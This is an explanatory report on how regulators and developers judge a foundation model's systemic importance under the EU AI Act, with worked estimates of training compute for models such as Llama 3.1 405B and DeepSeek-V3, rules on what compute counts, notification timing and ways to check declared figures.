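# Judging a Foundation Model's Systemic Importance Before Release: Training Compute, Training Cost, Capability Breadth and Distribution

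## What is being judged, and what can be known before release

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model trained on broad data that people can use or adapt for many tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The same model can draft a letter, summarise a contract and write a computer program. Other companies build products on these models, so a fault in one model can appear in hundreds of products at once. This is a large part of why some governments want stricter rules for foundation models with greater systemic importance. A model's systemic importance is the extent to which its failure, misuse or bias would harm a whole market or society, and not only its direct users.

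Nobody can measure systemic importance directly, especially before release, when the model has no users. Regulators, and developers who need to know which rules will apply to them, therefore use quantities they can count or estimate early. Four common ones are the amount of computation used to train the model, the cost of training, the range of tasks the model can do, and how widely it is likely to be distributed.

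The guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* treats the Act's term "general-purpose AI model" as roughly equivalent to "foundation model". Under the Act's definition, such a model must show significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

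### How developers train a model, and how to count the work

The developer first pre-trains the model by running an enormous amount of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numerical values that determine its output, until it predicts the data well. Meta pre-trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Rishi Bommasani's *Drawing Lines* (2023), an essay from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission calls pre-training the "foundational training run" that builds a model's general capabilities, and allows for smaller experimental runs beforehand. The passage is quoted in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance.

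Post-training covers what the developer does to the model after that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards those they prefer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised body of data, and often someone other than the original developer does it. A legal publisher might fine-tune a general model on its own commentaries so that it answers lawyers' questions better. Such a publisher rarely takes on a developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider under the guidelines (the organisation that places a model on the market under its own name) only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

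Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.5 is one FLOP. The training compute figure that matters most in EU law is 10^25 FLOPs. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 317 years to perform that many, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

There is less agreement on what to include in the total than on the unit. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators look at the pre-training run, although they grant that fine-tuning and similar work can raise a model's capabilities significantly. The EU counts more than this. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the total covers everything meant to improve the model's capabilities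 before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a computer produces). The same model could therefore have different totals, each correct under its own definition.

Compute is useful to regulators as an indicator, a measurable quantity that serves as evidence of something they cannot measure directly. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a presumption, a duty or a closer look begins. The Commission, for example, takes training compute of 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission says developers typically use that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large data set. But Clifford Chance notes that a model trained only to transcribe speech can pass 10^23 FLOP and still fall outside the category because it performs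 only one task.

### Three properties that one number often has to stand for

A regulator asking whether a model deserves heavier duties may be concerned about at least three different things: dangerous capability, market importance and compliance capacity. Dangerous capability is the model's ability to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, for example by helping an amateur break into a company's network. Market importance is how much users and businesses depend on the model, judged by its use, its revenue, the products built on it and the difficulty of replacing it. Compliance capacity is the developer's ability to meet regulatory duties, which require money, staff, expertise and access to the model.

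Inferring a model's capability, its reach and its developer's resources from training compute alone relies on three separate empirical claims, any of which can be false. The first is that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is likely to be capable. The second is that a capable model is likely to find customers, and the third is that a developer who paid for that much computing can also afford a safety team and lawyers.

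With 280 billion parameters, Gopher was among the largest language models of its day and highly capable for its time, but it had no market importance because Google kept it entirely to itself. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, took far less compute than the leading language models, yet Bommasani counts it among the models with broad influence on society and points to direct evidence that it contributed to AI-generated pornography. Both examples are old, but the mismatch does not depend on their age. A developer's capacity to comply can also differ from its model's importance. Bommasani observes that start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic were building some of the most influential models while they still looked minor by ordinary measures of company size, such as headcount. Meanwhile, large corporations with plenty of capacity to comply were training models that few people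 would miss, for narrow uses at the edge of their business.

### The EU AI Act's criteria

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the most detailed legal attempt to sort these models. It puts general-purpose models "with systemic risk" in a special category. Their providers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source models in this category also lose the exemptions that the Act gives to other open-source models.

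Article 3(65), reproduced in *Article 51* from the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the law, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, public health, people's safety or fundamental rights, public security, or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which in practice means through the products that other companies build on the model.

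Recital 111 explains high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and an unchanged model can meet it one year and fall short the next.

A model can enter the category by two routes under Article 51 of the Act. One is to have high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. A model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider may contest the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

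The other route is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first group. For that decision the Commission must take into account the seven criteria of Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
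- (c) training compute, in FLOP or through a combination of other variables such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text to text or text to image, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind, and special types of data such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
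- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the Act presumes once 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU have access to the model;
- (g) how many end-users have registered.

The criteria include all four quantities that regulators commonly estimate, but do not treat them equally. Training cost appears only in (c), as a proxy for compute. Two criteria concern reach, but only (f) sets a number, 10,000 business users. Reaching it establishes a presumption of market impact, which the Commission then weighs with everything else. It does not classify the model by itself, whereas reaching 10^25 FLOP provisionally does. No criterion concerns the developer's ability to comply.

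The texts also leave some doubt about whether reach alone is enough. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 likewise refers to capabilities "or an impact", but Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The Commission could therefore designate a mediocre model that half of Europe's businesses rely on if it followed the recital, but would have trouble doing so under a strict reading of the definition. The stricter reading is somewhat favoured because the articles are binding and a recital only helps to interpret them, though that reading must still give some meaning to the phrase about impact in Article 51.

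The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left these provisions unchanged. The amending regulation, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has applied since 27 July 2026 and deals mainly with high-risk AI systems. It rewrites the definition of a safety component in Article 3 and adds definitions for smaller companies there, but it does not change Article 51. It amends only Annexes I and VIII and adds a new Annex XIV. The European Commission's *Article 51*, taken from the consolidated law of the same date, still has the figure of 10^25.

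The Commission can change that figure, and the Annex XIII criteria, by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The legal publisher LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of the systemic-risk criteria. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for these models had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

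### Four bases for sorting models

Bommasani wrote his essay in November 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over how to treat foundation models, and it remains a good guide to the options. A government can sort models by the developer's properties, such as its size; by the resources spent on the model, such as compute or data; by evaluations of what the model does; or by the model's effect on society. Annex XIII uses all of these except the developer's properties.

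He rejects developer size, for the reasons already given. He is less critical of compute. People know how to measure it, and a developer can estimate it before development starts, which leaves time to prepare for the rules or change course. But compute doesn't reflect how a developer distributes the model, which shapes much of the model's effect. In 2023, he found evaluations promising but immature.

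That leaves effect, which he considers the right basis on first principles. Governments scrutinise a technology because of how it affects people, so the models that affect people most should get the most scrutiny. He had a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts its strictest rules on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly active users in the Union, regardless of how much computing power was used to build them.

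Bommasani acknowledges that a model has to spend time on the market before its effect can be measured. By then the government can no longer influence how the developer built the model, and the developer has had no warning of its new duties, although a grace period would make that less of a problem. Even after release, the effect is hard to measure because people often use a foundation model through another company's product. He suggests counting the applications that depend on a model, or adding up their users, but concedes that the second method counts a person practising Spanish on Duolingo the same as a banker at Morgan Stanley. His preferred solution was to require providers of high-risk AI systems to declare in a public register which foundation models they rely on.

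Bommasani's argument is strongest for harms that build up gradually and that a regulator can still correct, such as biased answers in a widely used hiring tool. It is weaker where one misuse could be very serious, or where the developer publishes the model's weights (the file of parameters) for anyone to download, since no one can recall the copies later. The Act's definition covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so the EU need not wait for harm. But foreseeing an effect again means relying on indicators. Bommasani saw potential in mixing the bases, as the Act does.

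### When each quantity becomes knowable

The law requires the first decision very early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* points out that this can happen before training is complete. When the rules began to apply in August 2025, the Commission expected notification even from providers who were only planning to train such a model. At that stage there is a compute estimate and a budget, but no finished model to test and no registered users, whose number is one of the criteria in Annex XIII.

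Breadth of ability becomes clearer with testing but remains an estimate for a long time, because users try things that testers did not think of. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Distribution is the last to become known. Before release, a developer knows its own plans and perhaps some signed contracts, but has to forecast the rest.

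The developer holds most of the evidence throughout. Providers must keep technical documentation, including figures on computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. The Commission's summary of that documentation does not list the model's cost. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Since 2 August the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Journalists and academics have no such powers, and in 2023 Bommasani found that most companies did not publish their compute or usage. Even the developer cannot count the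 users of a model that anyone can download.

Seen from inside the developer, which knows more than anyone else, the four quantities come into view roughly like this:

| Moment | Training compute | Training investment | Capability breadth | Distribution | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Estimated, from the planned run | Estimated, from the budget | Unknown; at best a guess from earlier models | Unknown, apart from intentions | Developer; its cloud supplier knows the capacity booked |
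| Training | Estimated, more closely as the run proceeds | Estimated; spending to date is known | Estimated in part, from tests of unfinished versions | Unknown, apart from intentions | Developer and cloud supplier; the Commission, for compute, after notification |
| Testing | Known for pre-training; the total is still growing | Known for the main run; estimated for staff and failed experiments | Estimated, from benchmarks and trials | Estimated, from the release plan and early contracts | Developer; outside testers, for their own results |
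| Release | Known | Known for the main run; estimated for the rest | Estimated | Channels known; reach estimated | Developer; the AI Office, on request |
| Six months later | Known for the released version; updates may add to it | Mostly known, once the accounts are complete | Estimated, on much better evidence | Known for services the developer runs; estimated for downloaded copies | Developer, cloud platforms and companies building on the model; no one has a full count of downloaded copies in use |

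## Estimating training compute

Training compute depends mostly on the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. The developer chooses both before training, so the figure is available early. It can be calculated from the model's design and data (the parameter method) or from the chips used and how long they run (the hardware method).

### The parameter method

A language model processes text mostly by multiplying and adding. For every token, it multiplies each active parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Engineers call this the forward pass, and it ends with a prediction of the next token. The training software then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes two calculations as large as the forward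 one, since the software has to trace the error back to the previous layer and also work out the correction to the current layer's own parameters. That adds four operations, for a total of six:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Text that the developer trains on twice counts twice. The formula is old but still standard. For example, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to open models from several companies.

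The word "active" matters because of mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 this way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

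6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That estimate is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means that every parameter works on every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training budget as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

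6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama therefore took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, although it has fewer parameters in total.

The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest treatment of the problem. (Heim and Koessler's paper of similar title is a different work.) For Llama 3.1 405B, the study compares the simple result with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25 operations, a difference of 6% or 7%. Meta trained the model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5% of the training on very long ones. The omission is larger for DeepSeek-V3.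 *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts its training compute at 250 billion operations per token, against 222 billion from the formula.

Erben and colleagues warn that a developer who trains mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens needs a more detailed calculation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a less helpful test in a footnote, which treats the formula as safe when the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. A model with a billion parameters passes that test even on texts of a million tokens, where attention could account for most of the compute.

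The more recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes very close to the EU's threshold. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) gives its release date as April 2026 and lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports 33 trillion training tokens. Estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. If attention added as much as it did for DeepSeek-V3, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25. It probably adds less, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a compressed form of attention, but adding about 3% would be enough to reach the threshold.

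### The hardware method

Someone who knows the chips but not the model can multiply four other numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the highest number of operations per second on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at usually 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would have needed about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

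DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It reports using 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour): 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. The total is about 10^10 chip-seconds, so if each chip had run at 989 trillion operations per second throughout, they would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations. The parameter method gives 3.3 × 10^24, which matches this method at a utilisation of 33%.

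The real utilisation was somewhat higher. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 39% of the peak. At that speed, the pre-training hours alone give 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying their figure of 250 billion operations per token by 14.8 trillion tokens gives the same total. Most of the gap between the two methods was therefore work that the simple formula omits. They also report processing 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, pre-training would take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what the technical report gives. All these numbers come from DeepSeek, though, so their agreement shows that the company's figures are consistent, but not that they are true.

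"Utilisation" also has more than one definition. When a language model is trained, each token is compared only with earlier tokens, so only half of the full table of comparisons between tokens is needed. Some engineers count the whole table anyway, which raises the figures for the same chips doing the same work to 432 trillion operations per second and 44% utilisation.

The number format makes a bigger difference. Chips can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and they calculate about twice as fast with 8. DeepSeek used an 8-bit format for most of the heavy multiplication and kept more precise formats for sensitive parts such as attention. An estimator could take either 989 trillion or about 1,978 trillion operations per second as the peak. With the higher peak, the utilisation that matches 3.3 × 10^24 operations falls from 33% to 17%, even though the chips did the same amount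 of work.

The trouble starts when someone combines the peak speed for one format with a utilisation measured against the other. The table applies different assumptions to the same 2.788 million GPU-hours:

| Assumption | Peak, in trillion operations per second | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the parameter method, 16-bit peak | 989 | 33% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Matches the parameter method, 8-bit peak | 1,978 | 17% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
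| DeepSeek's measured speed | 989 | 39% | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| A guess of 50%, 16-bit peak | 989 | 50% | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| A guess of 50%, 8-bit peak | 1,978 | 50% | 9.9 × 10^24 |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 in the bottom row is within 1% of the EU threshold and three times as high as the parameter method's estimate. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts the same whatever its format, including 8-bit operations. The format matters only for choosing the right peak speed. When jobs in different formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, and accept that this may overstate the total.

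The European Commission assumes 50% utilization in the worked examples in its annex, and one of the results looks wrong. For an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, the annex converts 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s into 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the parameter method, a model of that size would need about 100 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, nearly three times the highest token count in the annex's other examples. Either the chips ran far below half their peak speed or the hours include other work. Chips are often harder to keep busy when training a small model, so an estimate from GPU-hours alone can be several times too high.

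### What counts towards the total

Both methods need a rule about which compute to include. The Commission's general rule, which follows Recital 111, is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that would count only operations that update the released model's parameters and operations that produce training material specific to the model's current state and of little use for training another model.

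The two sets of rules give these results for the main activities. Distillation means training a model to imitate the output of another model, the teacher. Merging means combining the parameters of several models into one.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible | Does not count if the data could be used to train other models |
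| Distillation | The teacher's training does not count; its work for the student does, under the general rule | The same |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Operations actually performed | Active parameters only, which comes to the same |
| Merging | The compute behind all the combined parameters | A shared base model once, plus the separate training of each version |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates and generated answers count, under the general rule; training a separate reward model does not | Updates and answers specific to the model count |
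| Failed runs and experiments | Do not count | Do not count |

The clearest disagreement is over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude most of it, because a developer can store it and use it for many models, and because nobody can reliably tell from a data set which model generated it. They also point out that the compute used per example is arbitrary, because a developer might generate ten answers to keep one, or a hundred. The Commission counts every sample, so if a developer generates 100 and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The Commission has the stronger legal position, since Recital 111 names synthetic data generation, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge this. But its rule is hard to follow when the data come from another company's model, because the developer doesn't know that model's size or hardware.

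When a model is trained by distillation, its compute total can vary widely depending on how much of the teacher's compute is counted. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives three figures for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model's own training comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the teacher's forward passes brings the total to 2.5 × 10^24, and adding the teacher's training as well brings it to 5.8 × 10^24. The second figure is the closest to the EU's rules. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models as a teacher during DeepSeek-V3's post-training. If the reported GPU-hours leave out generating R1's answers, the EU total would be higher than a total calculated from those hours.

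In reinforcement learning, each token the model generates takes about two operations per active parameter, since there is no backward pass, but the developer may generate far more text than it trains on. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move took 10^11, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute.

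Language models have not come close to that ratio, but the share of post-training has grown. The same study estimates that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it, and reports that post-training took about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1. Counting only pre-training therefore gives a good enough estimate for Llama but one that is clearly too low for R1.

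Merging models can affect the total even more. If a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model, the total under the Commission's rule is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, because they expect such a combination to draw on existing abilities rather than create many new ones. They concede that a developer could use this counting method to hide compute, although they know of no evidence that anyone does.

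Both sets of rules exclude failed experiments, however expensive they were. The Commission reasons that these experiments improve the model only through what people learn from them. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours also excludes earlier research and trial runs, which matters more for cost than for compute. Providers can also leave out safety testing and the calculations that some developers repeat to save memory. The chips still perform these repeated calculations, so a provider using the hardware method must ensure that its utilisation figure excludes them.

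DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the threshold that such details could decide its classification. The pre-training estimate is only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short of 10^25. DeepSeek says that in post-training it first trained separate specialist models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model. If the specialists count as teachers, the compute used to train them is excluded from the total. The Commission's exemption for teachers applies even where the teacher and student are the same model, which supports treating the specialists as teachers. But the general rule still counts the compute used for the distillation itself, including generating the text that the models produce for it, and that alone might use up the remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

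### When a provider must estimate and notify

The European Commission says providers should make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins, because by then they have planned the run and reserved the chips. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two-week notification period starts. The provider reports the amount in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it made the estimate, including any approximations.

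A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold still has to track its actual and expected compute use during training and for as long as it keeps developing the model, because plans can change partway through. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on another trillion tokens, for example, would add about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and bring its pre-training estimate almost exactly to 10^25.

The Act's phrase "becomes known" leaves open when a company knows that its model will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues list six possible moments:

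| Moment | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough size of the model, maximum compute available |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Approximate parameters and amount of data |
| Small-scale trial runs | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings |
| Committing resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
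| Starting the training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| Completing the training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | Final compute |

They choose to require notice when the developer commits resources to the training run. By then the developer has settled the configuration and knows from trial runs what utilisation to expect, so the estimate should be reliable, but most of the compute has not yet been used. Earlier notice would give the regulator more time to prepare, but would also produce reports about models that the developer later shrinks or cancels. Notice at the end of training would give an exact figure, but too late for the regulator to prepare before the model existed.

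The study gives inconsistent figures for the length of this warning. The table puts the commitment at no more than two weeks before training, while the summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. The warning is short on any of these figures, and a provider that wants to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities has to rely on forecasts and comparisons with earlier models. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest two further reports, one when training ends and one when the model is final.

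Their choice works well for developers who train in one large, separate run. It works less well for a company that trains the same model continuously, because the company may not commit the resources on any single day. For that case, they suggest that the company give notice when it adopts a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. This seems sensible, but someone would still have to choose the period, and a company could plan in shorter steps to delay the notice.

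### Checking a declared figure

The simplest check is to calculate the total both ways. Erben and colleagues would require every provider to do this and take the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product). The Commission lets providers use either method, or another one, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% in their best judgement. But it can ask for the missing inputs.

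For 23 models with enough published information, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work by Sevilla and others, who found that the methods differed by a factor of two at most, even when some of the inputs were guesses. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is within about 20% of each, which is well within the Commission's margin. But these figures measure how far the methods differ from each other, and both can miss the same thing, such as synthetic data generated by another company's model. The 23 models also came from unusually open developers. Where a company publishes neither its token count nor its chip hours, there is no good reason to expect outsiders' estimates to stay within a factor of two.

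Outsiders can misestimate training compute even when the main inputs are public. *Scaling with Collapse* puts Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B at 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. The same table lists 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, for which the simple formula gives only 3.5 × 10^24. The gap most likely comes from the compute attributed to attention, since assuming that Alibaba trained the model on 131,000-token texts throughout gives almost exactly the higher figure. Developers usually save such long texts for a short stage near the end of training, as Meta did with Llama, so the lower figure is probably much closer to the true total.

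Deliberate under-reporting is harder for a regulator to detect. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the two methods' estimates as implausible and therefore as evidence of a breach. That test is too loose for models near the threshold. A provider that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 would escape the duties, although the true figure is less than four times the declared one. A third estimate, based on the electricity used in training, would make a false figure harder to construct. But the provider supplies the electricity figure too, and a careful one could falsify all three consistently.

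Stronger evidence has to come from outside the developer. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which record how many chips a customer used and for how long. Those records give an upper limit on the size of a training run. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could volunteer them as proof, because the legal basis for demanding them is unclear and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. The records are weak evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when a developer divides its work among several suppliers.

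Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but outsiders still have to rely on the developer's report for the number of training tokens. A regulator could also investigate a model whose test scores are far higher than expected for its declared compute. The developer might equally have found a more efficient way to train, so high scores can justify questions but are only weak evidence that it under-reported compute.

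None of this helps if a company never declares the run. To find undeclared runs, regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters and require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, as banks must. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, included both ideas and set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could reach the EU threshold in about three days. Researchers have also proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology isn't ready and would need agreement among governments and manufacturers worldwide. Employees are a more immediate source of information. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, and an engineer who has seen the training logs could expose a false figure that regulators could not detect by calculation.

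## How well training compute identifies the most capable models

Counting a model's training compute helps a regulator only if models with more of it tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler make the fullest argument that they do in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which considers compute the most suitable measure currently available for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Larger training runs have tended to produce better models. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without the developer revealing how the model works. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a compute threshold mostly spares small companies. The threshold is difficult to evade because a developer that cuts compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model.

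Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as a first filter, and to let tests of the model decide which precautions its developer must take. They do not claim that compute measures danger, and they grant that such tests are better evidence of risk, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Compute can be known early and is easy to check, but that would be of little use if it did not track capability.

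### From compute to loss, and from loss to tasks

The main evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one, averaged over the text. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

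Researchers at DeepMind, now part of Google's AI division, fitted a well-known scaling law in 2022 while developing a model called Chinchilla. For a model with the best balance of size and data, it works out at roughly:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 0.22 × (compute ÷ 10^24)^−0.15

Training cannot bring the loss below 1.69, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. With 10^24 FLOP, the loss is 1.91. Ten times as much compute shrinks the excess over 1.69 by about 30%, which brings the loss to 1.85, and another tenfold increase brings it to 1.80. The gains get smaller, but they are regular enough for developers to forecast a large model's loss from much smaller trial runs. The exact numbers hold only for DeepMind's data and methods.

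A model's loss is not enough to predict how well it will do a particular task. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are ordinary words in ordinary sentences. A fall from 1.91 to 1.85 could come from better prediction of chemistry text or of casual conversation. Many tasks also require a long run of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in 12% of attempts, compared with 36% at 95% per step and 82% at 99%. A small, steady improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden jump on one task and make no difference to another. The training text also matters. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's accuracy on a test tracks how often the test's vocabulary appeared in its training data.

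Compute still ranks models fairly well when the developer and the method stay the same. The table compares pre-training compute, calculated by the parameter method, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Date | Pre-training compute, in FLOP | Index score |
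|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 94.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 103.4 |
| Llama 2 34B | July 2023 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 102.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 113.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 136.5 |

Within the Llama 2 family, ten times as much compute goes with a score 19 points higher. The 34B model scored half a point below the 13B model, but that difference is far smaller than the margin of error. Between companies, however, compute was a poorer guide. DeepSeek-V3 scored almost nine points higher than Llama 3.1 405B eight months later, with less than a tenth of the pre-training compute. Some of that lead probably comes from post-training, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still have included Llama 3.1 405B and missed DeepSeek-V3, the more capable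 model.

### Why the same compute buys more each year

Developers keep finding better designs and training methods, so they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in August 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 two years earlier. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, so by these figures better methods have contributed more to capability than larger training runs.

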